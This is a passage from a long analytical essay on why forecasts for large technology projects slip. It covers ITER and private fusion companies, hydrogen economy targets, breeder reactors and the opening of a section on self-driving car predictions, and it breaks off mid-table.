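The students didn't need to attract investors or persuade a parliament, so honest optimism alone can produce errors of this size. But a thesis is a small task that one person controls. Large construction projects have professional planners, who ought to forecast more accurately.

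In *How Big Things Get Done* (2023), Bent Flyvbjerg, a Danish researcher who collects data on large projects, and Dan Gardner report that only 8.5 per cent of the more than 16,000 projects in a database met both their budget and their schedule. Large dams are among the more useful comparisons for timing because, like fusion reactors, they are expensive, built to order and useless until nearly complete. *Should We Build More Large Dams?* (2014), by Atif Ansar, Flyvbjerg and two colleagues, covers 245 of them. Eight in ten finished late, and the average dam took 44 per cent longer than planned.

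### Honest error or strategy

Flyvbjerg doubts that optimism is the whole explanation. With Mette Skamris Holm and Søren Buhl, he compared the estimated and final costs of 258 transport projects in *Underestimating Costs in Public Works Projects* (2002). Nearly nine in ten cost more than estimated, and the estimates had not improved in 70 years. The researchers argued that honest forecasters would have learned from so many mistakes, and concluded that promoters deliberately understate costs to get their projects approved. Promoters have the same incentive to promise early completion dates.

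One weakness in their argument is that a lack of improvement does not prove dishonesty. The thesis students had also missed earlier deadlines and had not learned from them. Selection can produce the same pattern even if nobody is biased. If ten teams make honest estimates with random errors, and a government funds the cheapest and quickest proposal, it will usually choose one whose errors made it look cheaper or quicker than it would be.

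Distinguishing strategy from honest error would require comparing what planners said in public with what they believed in private, and no such comparison is available for ITER's early schedules. The 2016 schedule suggests that appearances mattered. It was designed to reach first plasma as quickly as possible, although ITER now describes that test as having "relatively minimal scientific value". An early, visible success would have helped the governments defend their spending. But the council also published the 2035 date for the real experiments, so it was probably not trying to hide how long they would take.

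### A reference-class correction for ITER

Kahneman and Tversky's remedy for the planning fallacy works whether the error is honest or deliberate. A forecaster finds a reference class of similar projects, measures how late they ran, and adjusts the new estimate by the same proportion:

corrected time = planned time × (actual time / planned time in similar projects).

In 2024, ITER's planners expected research operation in 10 years and deuterium–tritium operation in 15. Two earlier fusion machines took longer than planned. Counting from the 1976 plan, Princeton's TFTR reached first plasma in about 6.4 years, 1.3 times the planned 5. The National Ignition Facility took 12 years to build, 2.4 times the planned 5.

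| Reference case | Ratio | Research operation | Deuterium–tritium operation |
|---|---|---|---|
| ITER's 2024 schedule | 1 | 2034 | 2039 |
| TFTR | 1.3 | 2037 | 2043–2044 |
| Average large dam | 1.44 | 2038 | 2046 |
| National Ignition Facility | 2.4 | 2048 | 2060 |

The average schedule overrun for dams is probably the best guide, because it comes from 245 cases, and two fusion machines are too few for a reliable average. It implies a delay of about four years for ITER's research operation and seven for deuterium–tritium operation. Even these delays would cause legal trouble because, according to the European auditors, a French decree requires ITER to be in operation before April 2037, and the project's treaty expires in 2042 unless the partners extend it.

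ITER's managers could reply that this correction is too harsh because its ratios describe projects at the start of construction. ITER already has most of its large parts, its 2024 schedule includes extra time for testing, and the project has kept to that schedule for more than two years. But applying the dams' ratio only to the eight years that remained in 2026 still gives late 2037 or 2038 for research operation. An earlier forecast would require evidence that ITER is no longer a typical large project, and the welding and testing will provide some.

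### What fusion companies promised

Private companies can choose small machines, change designs quickly and avoid the politics of seven governments. If ITER's delays come mainly from its size and organization, the companies should stay closer to their schedules.

In October 2014 the American defence company Lockheed Martin announced that it was developing a fusion reactor small enough to fit on a truck. It expected a prototype in five years and a working product in ten. Both dates have passed without a prototype or a product. This was the clearest failure of the group. Lockheed had ample money of its own, although it never said how much it was spending on the project.

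General Fusion, the Canadian company behind the "world first" of October 2026, announced in 2021 that it would build a demonstration machine in Britain and start operating it in 2025. It has not built that machine, and in 2023 it turned to a smaller one in Canada, which it expected to reach 100 million °C by 2025 and approach breakeven by 2026. The temperature it celebrated in 2026 was 12 million degrees, about an eighth of that target. General Fusion has since listed on the Nasdaq, raising $150 million, and expects to complete the programme in 2028, according to Physics World's *Private investment in fusion firms jumps by $4.5bn* (2026). The company was short of money for part of this period, so optimism may not be the only cause of the delays.

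Commonwealth Fusion Systems, which grew out of MIT, has done considerably better with its compact tokamak, SPARC. A successful test of its superconducting magnets in 2021 helped the company raise $1.8 billion, and at the time it expected SPARC to be running in 2025. In August 2026 the company still expected to start operating SPARC "in coming months", according to *Why CFS is confident we’ll demonstrate net fusion energy* (Shankland, 2026), a post on its blog. First plasma would come next, and breakeven some time later. If SPARC starts in early 2027, its start date will have slipped about two years over five and a half years, a rate of roughly 0.4.

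SPARC had the money it needed and its magnets worked, so this delay is hard to blame on funding or plasma physics. The delay is also small, with SPARC's schedule slipping at less than half the rate ITER's has since 2010. Shankland, a company employee, argues that breakeven should be easy because SPARC's design aims for a Q above 10. That margin is a good reason to expect the machine to pass breakeven eventually, but it is little help in predicting how long the engineers will need to get it working.

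### Helion's contract with Microsoft

In 2023 the American company Helion Energy signed a contract to open a fusion power plant called Orion by 2028 and supply Microsoft with 50 megawatts of electricity by 2029. It must pay penalties if it fails to deliver, according to Scientific American's *Helion Energy wants to build fusion power on a start-up timeline*.

In September 2026, *Helion quietly shifts goalpost on fusion energy* (Neuhauser, 2026) reported that Helion had removed from its website a forecast that its Orion plant would begin producing electricity by 2028. Helion now promised "initial operations" in 2028, without defining them. A Helion executive had told a conference that the plant would certainly not run at its full 50 megawatts that year and would not reach full power before 2029 or 2030.

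The original contract already allowed a year to build up to 50 megawatts, so the second statement is less of a retreat than it sounds. The change on the website is more serious because a plant could be connected to the grid and start "initial operations" without supplying any electricity. Neither company would say whether that would satisfy the contract.

Helion had already weakened an earlier goal. In 2021 it said that its prototype, Polaris, would demonstrate net electricity, meaning more than the machine consumes, as soon as 2024. By 2026 the goal was only to demonstrate "electricity from fusion", which any amount would satisfy. Helion explained that "net electricity" was poorly defined and confusing. The original milestone no longer has a date, so its slippage rate cannot be calculated. A company that replaces its milestones can seem to stay on schedule indefinitely.

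Helion's design, which has no steam turbine, explains why its dates could be so early. The machine fires two rings of plasma into each other and compresses them with a magnetic field. As the hot plasma expands, it pushes back on the field and drives a current directly into the machine's coils. If the machine recovers a fraction e of the energy in the plasma, it gets back all the energy it put in when

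e × (1 + Q) = 1.

With the 95 per cent recovery that Helion claims for its technology, a Q of about 0.05 would be enough. With 85 per cent it would need about 0.18, more than three times as much. Both are far below the 2.6 that a magnetic plant with a turbine needs to run its own heating. (This simple version ignores losses on the way in, and the energy that neutrons carry away.)

Critics doubt that the plasma will behave as Helion expects. The physicist Timothée Nicolas calculated that a machine like Polaris probably could not produce enough fusion energy to cover its losses. Helion assumes that the nuclei can stay much hotter than the electrons, which would reduce the energy the machine needs, but Karl Lackner's group in Germany disputes this. John Slough, a co-founder who has split with the company, believes that the violent collisions in Helion's machine will make the plasma unstable.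 Helion replies that its pulses end before the instabilities can grow or the nuclei can cool. Outsiders can't easily judge who is right because the company publishes very little data. By mid-2026 it had published no results showing net power from Polaris.

The penalties in the Microsoft contract are some evidence that Helion believed its own date, since a company that expected to miss it would be reluctant to accept them. But the size of the penalties is not public, and early dates help companies raise money. Neuhauser writes that Helion's bold claims helped it raise $1.5 billion. A week after that report, Helion added $35 million to its latest funding round (Stiffler, 2026, *Helion funding round grows to $500M*), so doubts about the 2028 date evidently did not deter every investor.

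### Investment and industry surveys

Private fusion companies are no longer short of money. The Fusion Industry Association, a trade group, counted $1.9 billion of investment up to 2021. By July 2026 the total had reached $14.24 billion, including $4.48 billion raised in the previous year, according to World Nuclear News' *Fusion industry raised USD4.5 billion in past year, report says* (2026). The last figure is not quite comparable with earlier ones because it is the first to include investment in companies that were going public.

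The companies say they need much more. In the Fusion Industry Association's *The global fusion industry in 2025* (2025), the median company wanted about $700 million to bring its first plant into operation, and the companies together wanted $77 billion. The median looks low, since Commonwealth Fusion Systems had already raised more than that for SPARC, which will not generate electricity.

The association also asks companies each year when fusion will supply the grid. Their answers seem to show confidence falling as investment rises.

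| Survey | Companies surveyed | Expect fusion power on the grid | Date used |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 45 | 89% | End of the 2030s |
| 2025 | 53 | 84% | End of 2040 |
| 2026 | 56 | 71% | "By the 2030s" |

Much of this fall may come from calculating the two percentages from different totals. In 2025 only 45 of the 53 companies surveyed answered the question, and 38 of them chose 2040 or earlier. That is 84 per cent of those who answered but 72 per cent of all the companies surveyed. If the 71 per cent for 2026 is a share of all 56 companies, which would be 40 of them, almost nothing changed. It is unclear from the published summaries of the 2026 survey which total the association used. But in 2025 it described the 35 companies that chose 2031 to 2040 as "two-thirds of respondents", which is correct only as a share of all 53.

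The sample also changed in 2026, when six companies joined the survey and three left, according to the Nuclear Industry Association's *Fusion industry attracts record annual funding of $4.48bn* (2026). The choice of starting year matters too. Physics World compared the 71 per cent with "over two-thirds" in 2021 and concluded that confidence had grown.

Answers about 2035 are a clearer sign of slippage. In 2024, 70 per cent of the companies expected fusion power on the grid by the end of 2035, the American Nuclear Society reported. In 2025, only 24 of the 45 companies that answered, or 53 per cent, expected this. Eight companies were new to the 2025 survey, but even if all eight answered and chose later dates, the figure for the others would be only 65 per cent. The drop is probably real, though the change in which companies took part may exaggerate it.

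The 2025 survey included a comparison similar to the one in the thesis experiment. Asked about their own plants, 31 of 41 companies expected to deliver power to the grid by 2035, but only 24 of 45 expected anyone to do so by then. A company that expects to deliver power by 2035 should also expect someone to, so the answers are consistent only if at least seven of the eight companies that skipped the second question were among the 31. The association attributes such differences to different companies answering each question. It is more likely that some companies, like the students, were more realistic about everyone else's schedule than about their own.

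## Predictions of a hydrogen economy

Hydrogen energy is a good test of whether forecasts can slip for decades when the basic science already works. Chemists were splitting water with electricity by 1800, and William Grove built the first fuel cell in 1839. ITER and the fusion companies, by contrast, still have to show that their plasmas will behave as expected, so unresolved physics could explain their delays.

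A hydrogen economy is an energy system in which hydrogen carries much of the energy from where people produce it to vehicles, factories and homes. People have to make the hydrogen, because very little of it occurs naturally in pure form. The world used more than 100 million tonnes in 2025, almost all of it in refineries and industry, according to the International Energy Agency's (IEA's) *Global Hydrogen Review 2026*. Nearly all of this came from fossil fuels, and the IEA estimates that making it released about 1 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide, more than Indonesia and France emit combined.

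Green hydrogen is made from water using renewable electricity. An electrolyser passes a current through the water, splitting it into hydrogen at one electrode and oxygen at the other. A fuel cell reverses the reaction. Hydrogen loses electrons at one electrode, and they flow through a circuit as useful current to the other, where they react with oxygen to help form water. The IEA's wider category, low-emissions hydrogen, also includes hydrogen made from fossil fuels if the plant captures its carbon dioxide.

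### Three waves of forecasts

*Imagining a hydrogen economy* (Frowijn, Baneke and Kramer, 2025) identifies three waves of high expectations. The first came in the 1970s, the second ran from the mid-1990s to the late 2000s, and the third began in the late 2010s.

The chemist John Bockris coined the phrase "hydrogen economy" in a 1970 talk at General Motors, according to *Hydrogen for a Net-Zero Carbon World*. Two years later he and John Appleby predicted that by 2000 nuclear reactors would generate electricity more cheaply than conventional power stations. They wanted to put large reactors at sea and send the energy ashore as hydrogen, which they thought would cost less than sending electricity over long distances. Some of the reactors would use fusion, so their hydrogen forecast depended partly on the fusion forecasts of the time.

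Fission also fell short of expectations. In the 1970s the International Atomic Energy Agency expected the world to have about 2,500 gigawatts (GW) of nuclear capacity by 2000, but the actual figure was just under 350 GW. Frowijn and colleagues attribute the end of the first wave of interest in hydrogen to this stagnation and to a lack of support outside a small group of scientists. The title of Science News' *Second Thoughts on the Hydrogen Economy* (1973) suggests that doubts appeared early.

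Bockris (1976), in *The Energy Future and the Chemical Fuels*, complained that the subject was "fraught with optimistic illusions". He calculated from estimates of coal reserves that the world had 35 to 50 years, or until between 2011 and 2026, to stop relying on fossil fuels. This was more a deadline than a forecast, but the shortage he expected did not occur, and fossil fuels still supply about four-fifths of the world's energy. In January 1993, an article in an American Physical Society newsletter described wide agreement that the transition was inevitable. Estimates of its timing ranged from decades to a century or more, which is so open-ended that hardly any event could prove the forecast wrong.

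Carmakers led the second wave of predictions. In 1997 Daimler-Benz spoke of making 100,000 fuel-cell vehicles a year by about 2005, but in 2005 it had only test vehicles on the road. In January 2003 President George W. Bush proposed spending $1.2 billion on hydrogen research, and hoped that the first car driven by a child born that year could run on hydrogen. His Hydrogen Fuel Initiative aimed to have such cars in showrooms by 2020.

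Bush's forecast was correct as worded. A child born in 2003 could start driving in 2019, and Toyota had been selling its fuel-cell car, the Mirai, in California since 2015. But very few people bought fuel-cell cars. Toyota hoped to sell 30,000 fuel-cell vehicles a year from about 2020. In 2025 the IEA counted just over 7,000 fuel-cell car sales by all manufacturers worldwide, mostly in South Korea, with five in China.

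In the third wave, governments set most of the targets. By early 2025 more than 60 countries had hydrogen strategies, according to *Green hydrogen* (2025), a summary from the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research. Governments were now more interested in industry and heavy transport than in cars, and expected to produce the hydrogen with wind and solar power instead of nuclear reactors.

| Year of forecast | Forecaster | Prediction or target | Horizon (years) | Outcome |
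|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1972 | Bockris and Appleby | Nuclear electricity cheaper than conventional by 2000 | 28 | Not generally |
| 1997 | Daimler-Benz | 100,000 vehicles a year by about 2005 | 8 | Test vehicles only |
| 2003 | US government | Cars in showrooms by 2020 | 17 | Met, with tiny sales |
| 2015 | Toyota | 30,000 vehicles a year from about 2020 | 5 | About 7,000 cars from all makers in 2025 |
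| 2020 | European Union | 6 GW of electrolysers by 2024 | 4 | About 0.7 GW in all of Europe at the end of 2025 |
| 2020 | European Union | 40 GW of electrolysers by 2030 | 10 | 2.4 GW by the end of 2026 if projects open on time |
| 2022 | China | About 50,000 fuel-cell vehicles by 2025 | 3 | About 47,000 |

China is the exception in the table because it nearly met its target. That target had a short horizon, and the government paid for the vehicles. China's new target is 100,000 fuel-cell vehicles by 2030.

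### Announced projects and finished ones

Company announcements name a site, a size and an opening year, so they ought to be more reliable than national targets, which are partly political. *The green hydrogen ambition and implementation gap* (Odenweller and Ueckerdt, 2025) tested them using the 2021, 2022 and 2023 editions of the IEA's project database. It followed 190 green hydrogen projects that developers had at some point scheduled to open in 2023, and checked which ones were running.

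In 2021 developers expected to add 4.3 GW of electrolysers in 2023. Their forecast fell to 2.6 GW in 2022 and to 1.0 GW by 2023. They added 0.3 GW, or 7 per cent of the 2021 forecast.

| Projects listed for 2023 in | Capacity (GW) | On time | Delayed | Disappeared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 4.3 | Almost none | 86% | 14% |
| 2022 | 2.6 | 3% | 76% | 21% |

Even the 7 per cent figure overstates the accuracy of the forecasts made in 2021, because almost none of the 0.3 GW came from projects on that year's list. Most of it came from plants that developers announced later or had first scheduled for another year. Firm commitments helped surprisingly little. Of the capacity that in 2022 was already under construction or had a final investment decision, the point at which a company commits the money, only 8 per cent opened on schedule.

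The success rate for 2022 was similar, at 6 per cent. Both years were unusual because the pandemic had disrupted supplies, European electricity prices had soared and interest rates were rising. Odenweller and Ueckerdt therefore leave open whether such low success rates are normal for green hydrogen. They also warn that the database may have missed some projects, and that a project can disappear from it without having been abandoned.

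Later figures suggest that the projects were delayed by years, but not indefinitely. The projects announced by 2021 would have brought the world's total to 7.1 GW by the end of 2023. The actual total did not pass 4 GW until 2025, and the IEA counts another 2.5 GW under construction for 2026. If those plants open on time, the world should reach 7.1 GW in 2027, after a wait of five to six years instead of two. The formula for the true wait then gives a slippage rate of about 0.6.

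Forecasts for 2030 grew while short-term ones were failing. Between the 2021 and 2023 editions, the capacity that developers promised by 2030 rose from 161 to 422 GW, although 97 per cent of it had no investment decision. In 2026 the IEA found that almost 28 GW had an investment decision and a planned start by 2030. That is about 7 per cent of the 422 GW, the same share that developers managed in 2023. Another 17 GW has a strong chance of starting by 2030, which would raise the share to 11 per cent.

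### Cancellations in 2025 and 2026

According to the IEA's June 2026 review, electrolyser capacity doubled in 2025, with China building nearly three-quarters of the new capacity. Production of low-emissions hydrogen rose by 20 per cent to almost 1 million tonnes, still under 1 per cent of all hydrogen. But the production that developers had announced for 2030 fell from 37 to 27 million tonnes in a year. Cancellations account for 30 per cent of that drop, delays beyond 2030 for 25 per cent, and paused projects for 15 per cent. The rest comes from projects that the IEA stopped counting because they had reported no progress for at least three years.

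Even short-range estimates were too high. The IEA's 2025 review overestimated the capacity running at the end of that year by 700 megawatts.

Customers withdrew as well. In March 2025 the German company Thyssenkrupp Steel suspended the largest tender for hydrogen in steelmaking because the bids were too expensive. South Korea cancelled a tender for electricity from clean hydrogen that October. In January 2026 Honda and General Motors decided to stop making fuel cells at their joint American plant. Aberdeen, Liverpool and Dijon have given up on hydrogen buses. Developers who delayed or dropped projects most often cited high costs combined with too little public support. They also mentioned permits, unclear rules and a lack of buyers.

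### From electricity to wheels

For cars, the high cost starts with the number of steps between the power station and the wheels. Using typical round figures for each step, 100 units of renewable electricity shrink like this:

| Fuel-cell car | Units left | Battery car | Units left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electrolysis (70% efficient) | 70 | Power lines (95%) | 95 |
| Compression and transport (85%) | 60 | Charging and battery (88%) | 84 |
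| Fuel cell (55%) | 33 | | |
| Electric motor (92%) | 30 | Electric motor (92%) | 77 |

A battery car travels about two and a half times as far as a hydrogen car on the same electricity, so a hydrogen supplier would need about two and a half times as many wind turbines for the same traffic, plus electrolysers and filling stations.

Better engineering can narrow the gap but not close it. Bockris explained that a fuel cell could in theory turn nearly all of its fuel's available energy into electricity, but only while delivering almost no current. Drawing current lowers the voltage:

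working voltage = ideal voltage − overpotential,

where the overpotential is the voltage lost in driving the reaction, and it grows as the current rises. A car needs a large current, so it cannot run near the ideal. Electrolysers lose energy for the same reason, and a hydrogen car suffers both losses.

In the 1970s this weakness did not look serious. Bockris compared fuel cells, which convert 50 to 60 per cent of their fuel's energy, with engines that converted only a fifth to a third. He was right that fuel cells were more efficient, but their main competitor turned out to be the lithium-ion battery, which went on sale in 1991. Manufacturers first improved it for cameras, phones and laptops, and the price of battery packs fell by about 90 per cent between 2010 and 2024. In 2024 people bought more than 17 million battery and plug-in hybrid cars.

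Hydrogen vehicles will find it hard to catch up with battery vehicles on fuel cost. China's government wants to cut the price of hydrogen to about $3.50 per kilogram. A kilogram contains 33 kilowatt-hours of energy, and the fuel cell and motor deliver about 17 of them to the wheels. At that price, each kilowatt-hour delivered costs 21 cents. A battery vehicle matches this if electricity costs 17 cents per kilowatt-hour at the charger, and is cheaper to run at any lower price.

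Heavy trucks were expected to be hydrogen's strongest market, because a battery big enough for long journeys is heavy and takes time to charge. China has more than 95 per cent of the world's 35,000 or so fuel-cell trucks, but according to the IEA, it has more than 25 times as many battery trucks.

### Cars, stations and supply

Even if hydrogen were cheap, it would face a second obstacle, which economists call a coordination problem. Drivers will not buy hydrogen cars without filling stations, companies will not build stations without cars to fill, and nobody will invest in large-scale production without customers. Such a problem can keep a technology out of the market even when everyone would gain from adopting it together.

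The number of vehicles a station needs to cover its costs is

vehicles = yearly cost of the station / (profit per kilogram × kilograms each vehicle uses a year).

A hydrogen station that costs $500,000 a year and earns $5 on each kilogram before those costs would need about 670 cars to break even, if each car used 150 kilograms a year. The European Union's planners assumed more than 300,000 fuel-cell vehicles by 2030 and required a station every 200 kilometres along main routes. The trade group Hydrogen Europe estimates that this would take 400 to 500 stations. Each station would then serve a similar number of vehicles, about 600 to 750.

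The expected vehicles did not arrive, and stations began to close. Europe had fewer than 170 at the end of 2025, down from the year before, and the European Commission is reviewing the requirement. A hydrogen shortage that began in February 2026 put nearly 60 per cent of California's stations out of service. Supply was meant to build demand for hydrogen cars, but owners who cannot refuel are unlikely to buy another, so supply failures reduce demand.

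Battery cars had a milder version of the same problem because their first owners could charge at home from the existing electricity grid. Public chargers followed as the number of cars grew.

China's results suggest that a government can solve the problem if it pays for all the parts together. Its programme subsidises groups of cities that meet targets for vehicles, filling stations and the price of hydrogen. It also concentrates on trucks, which each use about 3.5 tonnes of hydrogen a year, based on IEA figures. In the example above, 29 trucks could replace the 670 cars needed to keep the station in business, although a truck station would need larger equipment. But the subsidies do not make hydrogen trucks cheaper to run than battery ones, so the market may shrink if the government stops paying.

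Industrial projects face the same difficulty with more money at stake. In 2025 suppliers and customers signed agreements for about 1.7 million tonnes of low-emissions hydrogen a year, but only a fifth of that volume was under binding agreements. Odenweller and Ueckerdt point out that a steelmaker who converts a plant to hydrogen cannot easily go back, and risks depending on a fuel that stays expensive and scarce. A project may also need its plant, customer and pipeline to be ready at the same time, so a delay to one delays the whole project.

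### Fertiliser, steel and ships

Hydrogen's defenders can fairly argue that it should not be judged by its use in cars. Factories already use hydrogen as an ingredient in ammonia, most of which goes into fertiliser, and batteries cannot replace it there. Green hydrogen could supply these plants without any new vehicles or filling stations. It would also reduce dependence on imported gas, which became a stronger argument when the conflict in the Middle East closed the Strait of Hormuz in 2026. The price of urea, a common fertiliser, doubled between January and May. *IEA Global Hydrogen Review 2026* (2026), from GH2, an organization that promotes green hydrogen, presents food security as a main reason to invest.

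The IEA agrees about the long term but doubts that price shocks will get plants built. A spike in gas prices also made green hydrogen competitive for a time in 2022, but it was too short to justify building plants that run for 20 to 50 years. An Indian auction gives a better idea of the ordinary cost. Suppliers offered green ammonia at $570 to $750 per tonne, when imported ammonia cost $330 to $525. By March 2026, 11 of 13 fertiliser plants had signed contracts, although it is uncertain whether the government can cover the whole price difference.

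In steelmaking, hydrogen can replace the coal or gas that removes oxygen from iron ore. The Swedish company Stegra is building a plant with more than 700 megawatts of electrolysers, over a third of the capacity that Europe expected to add in 2026. Few other companies have followed, and by early 2026 steelmakers had signed contracts for less than 2 per cent of the hydrogen they had put out to tender.

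Ships are at an earlier stage. More than 100 can burn methanol or ammonia made from green hydrogen, but most of them still run on fossil fuels. Such ships account for over 7 per cent of the tonnage on order for delivery in 2027, but under 3 per cent of that for 2029. In October 2025 governments postponed a decision on global rules that would have favoured cleaner fuels.

Modern Power Systems reports that companies have taken more than 200 final investment decisions on low-emissions hydrogen projects since 2020, when only a handful of demonstration plants existed. The IEA calculates that committed projects could raise low-emissions hydrogen from under 1 per cent of the world's hydrogen supply to about 4 per cent by 2030, and compares this with solar power's rise from 1 per cent of electricity in 2015 to over 3 per cent in 2020. But the projects would have to open on time, which few did in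 2023. Solar panels are also mass-produced to identical designs, whereas much of a hydrogen plant has to be designed for its site.

### Why the hydrogen economy is late

Unsolved science explains very little of the delay. Physics matters mainly because it sets the conversion losses, and researchers understood those in the 1970s.

Lack of money explains more, especially in the early decades. In *strong candidacy of hydrogen for clean energy*, an undated appeal, Bockris complained that the US government spent less than $100 million a year on hydrogen and about $1 billion on fusion. His fusion figure looks too high for the magnetic programme alone, though he may have included lasers. Much more money was available for hydrogen after 2020. Governments had announced $308 billion in subsidies by September 2023, but Odenweller and Ueckerdt estimate that completing every project announced for 2030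 would take $1.3 trillion, or $0.5 trillion with a high carbon price. Under the 1976 fusion plan, money would have gone to building a fixed series of machines, whereas most of the hydrogen money would cover the price gap between green hydrogen and fossil fuels every year, and could run out without making hydrogen competitive.

Optimism is the explanation that best fits the announcements. Nearly all the large errors were too optimistic, and they persisted even in company schedules that looked only two years ahead. Some of this optimism is probably due to the planning fallacy, and some may be strategic, since developers can use announcements to attract attention and subsidies.

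The history of fuel-cell cars adds a fourth explanation, that a competing technology improved faster. This cannot explain the first missed targets, because Daimler-Benz's date of 2005 passed before any carmaker sold a lithium-ion car in large numbers. Cost and optimism must have caused that failure. But the delay gave batteries time to improve, and by the time fuel-cell cars went on sale, most buyers who wanted an electric car had a cheaper choice. Toyota and Honda are now turning to fuel cells for trucks.

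Fusion could be delayed in this way too. A demonstration plant might open on time and work as designed, but if solar panels and batteries had become cheaper in the meantime, the date for commercial fusion would still be pushed back.

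## Breeder reactors, driverless cars and quantum computers

Breeder reactors lost their market because uranium was cheap, and hydrogen cars lost most of theirs to battery-powered cars. Driverless cars missed their promised dates for years but now carry paying passengers in more than a dozen American cities. Quantum computers cannot yet break common encryption, but experts have recently brought forward their estimates of when one will.

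### The breeders expected by 2000

A breeder reactor makes more nuclear fuel than it uses. Only 0.7 per cent of natural uranium is uranium-235, which can sustain a chain reaction in an ordinary reactor. Nearly all the rest is uranium-238, which turns into plutonium, another usable fuel, after absorbing a neutron. When a fast neutron splits a plutonium nucleus, the fission releases more than enough neutrons to continue the reaction. A blanket of uranium around the core absorbs the spare neutrons and becomes new plutonium. In principle a breeder can get about a hundred times as much energy from each kilogram of uranium as an ordinary reactor does.

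Early experiments showed that breeder reactors could work. In December 1951 a small American breeder, EBR-I, lit four light bulbs and became the first nuclear power plant to generate electricity. In 1953 the US Atomic Energy Commission announced that the reactor had bred plutonium. No fusion reactor has yet generated electricity.

Official forecasts were confident. In 1969 the commission assumed that commercial breeders would arrive in 1984 (Cochran, Feiveson and colleagues, *Fast Breeder Reactor Programs*, 2010). In December 1976 André Giraud, the head of France's atomic energy agency, forecast 540 commercial breeders worldwide by 2000. He predicted that in 2025 there would be 2,766 reactors the size of Superphénix, the 1,240-megawatt breeder that France was starting to build.

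In 2000 the world had no working breeder of that size. Cochran and colleagues list 17 major breeders that six countries had completed by 2010, most of them small experiments or prototypes, and mention two more in Germany. Superphénix ran from 1985 to 1996 and generated less than 7 per cent of the electricity it could have produced at full power.

Japan's plans allow a calculation of the slippage rate, because the government kept publishing a date for the same milestone, commercial breeders.

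| Year of plan | Predicted date | Horizon (years) | Slippage rate since previous row |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1956 | 1970 | 14 | |
| 1967 | 1980 | 13 | 0.9 |
| 1987 | 2020–2030 | 33–43 | 2.3 |
| 2000 | About 2030 or later | 30 or more | 0.4 |
| 2006 | 2050 or later | 44 or more | 3.3 |

The rates use the midpoint of the 1987 range and the earliest date in the last two rows. Over the whole period, the forecast date slipped by 80 years in 50 years, a rate of 1.6 years per year. The date for the American demonstration fusion plant slipped at the same rate between the 1976 and 1990 plans.

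Tatsujiro Suzuki, who wrote the chapter on Japan, explains why the government kept setting new dates instead of giving up. A law had created an organization to develop breeders, and towns that accepted nuclear facilities received large annual payments. Japan also needed somewhere to send its used fuel. It could send the fuel to plants that extract plutonium, and future breeders were the justification for those plants. These reasons applied even if nobody believed that breeders would be ready on the stated date.

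### Cheap uranium and burning sodium

Planners wanted breeder reactors because they expected uranium to run out. In 1974 the US Atomic Energy Commission projected about 2,000 gigawatts of American nuclear capacity by 2008, but actual capacity that year was about 100 gigawatts. Prospectors also found much more uranium than expected, so there was little need for reactors that conserved it.

Some arithmetic shows how weak the case became. According to Cochran and colleagues, a kilogram of natural uranium yields about 47,000 kilowatt-hours of electricity in an ordinary reactor. At $130 a kilogram, the uranium costs about 0.3 cents per kilowatt-hour, and a breeder cannot save more than that. Even optimists expected breeders to cost at least a quarter more to build, or about $1,000 extra per kilowatt of capacity. If the owner pays 10 per cent of that each year and the plant runs 90 per cent of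 the time, the extra cost is

$100 / 7,884 hours ≈ 1.3 cents per kilowatt-hour.

Uranium would have to cost about $600 a kilogram before a breeder reactor's savings on uranium covered its extra construction cost, without counting the cost of extracting plutonium from used fuel. Between 1970 and 2009, the price of uranium was below $50 except during two peaks.

The reactors were also hard to run. Water slows neutrons down, so nearly all breeders have used liquid sodium to carry away the heat. Sodium burns in air and reacts violently with water, yet only thin metal separates it from water in the steam generators. Russia's BN-600 had 27 sodium leaks between 1980 and 1997, and 14 of them caused fires. A fire in 1995, and the operator's attempt to cover it up, stopped Japan's Monju reactor for more than 14 years. Repairs can take months or years because workers must first remove the fuel, drain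 the sodium and flush out the residue without causing an explosion.

The problems with sodium-cooled reactors were foreseeable by 1956, when Admiral Hyman Rickover, who ran the US Navy's reactor programme, gave up on using them in submarines. He called them "expensive to build, complex to operate" and slow to repair.

Breeders failed despite heavy spending. France spent the equivalent of about $17 billion on them between 1960 and 1986, and the Soviet Union and Russia spent an estimated $12 billion. Britain had spent £2.4 billion by 1984. The $50 billion that the richer countries reported covers research on all fission reactors, not just breeders. American politicians stopped funding a demonstration breeder at Clinch River in Tennessee, but only after its estimated cost rose from $699 million in 1972 to more than $4 billion in 1983. They also worried about weapons, because in 1974 India had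 exploded a nuclear device made with plutonium from its breeder programme.

The International Panel on Fissile Materials (IPFM), which published the history, is a group of arms-control experts with reason to dislike reactors that run on plutonium. Gennadi Pshakin, who wrote the history's chapter on Russia, did not share the overview's pessimism. But the cost comparison does not depend on anyone's view of weapons, and private electricity companies that disagreed with it were free to order breeders.

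### Fast reactors in 2026

Governments outside the West did not give up on breeders. *FR World Status* (Kriventsev, 2025) lists six fast reactors in operation in August 2025. Most breeders are fast reactors. The three large ones on the list are BN-600 and BN-800 in Russia and CFR-600 in China. The six have a combined capacity of about 2.2 gigawatts, while Giraud's 2,766 reactors would have had more than 3,000 gigawatts.

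India's first large breeder reached criticality, the start of a sustained chain reaction, on 6 April 2026. Builders started work in 2004 and planned to have it operating in 2010, but it took almost 22 years instead of six. That is about 3.6 times the planned duration, by the same measure used for ITER, and worse than the National Ignition Facility's 2.4. The estimated cost more than doubled, according to IPFM's *India's Prototype Fast Breeder Reactor reaches criticality* (2026).

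Nuclear News' *India's PFBR attains criticality at last* (2026) traces the Prototype Fast Breeder Reactor to a three-stage plan from the 1950s by Homi Bhabha, who also predicted controlled fusion within two decades. In 2008 India's nuclear agency expected to have five more breeders running by 2020. Officials have blamed suppliers, regulation, a late fuel plant and "first-of-a-kind technological issues" for the delays. A week after the reactor reached criticality, the agency had not announced when the reactor would enter operation.

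According to World Nuclear Association's *Fast Neutron Reactors*, Russia is building two more fast reactors, the lead-cooled BREST-OD-300 and the experimental MBIR, and plans nine fast units by 2042. Nuclear Engineering International reports that construction has begun on TerraPower's Natrium plant in the United States. Supporters now talk as much about reusing spent fuel and reducing waste as about a uranium shortage. These other uses have sustained development, but fast reactors are still far from being the main source of power that Giraud expected.

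### Musk's year-end forecasts

In September 2012 Sergey Brin, a co-founder of Google, said ordinary people would be able to use self-driving cars within five years. Elon Musk, the head of the carmaker Tesla, began making similar promises in 2013, and from 2019 he usually gave a date less than a year away.

| Date of forecast | What Musk expected | By |
|---|---|---|
| December 2015 | Complete autonomy | About the end of 2017 |
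| February 2019 | Trips from car park to destination without intervention | End of 2019 |
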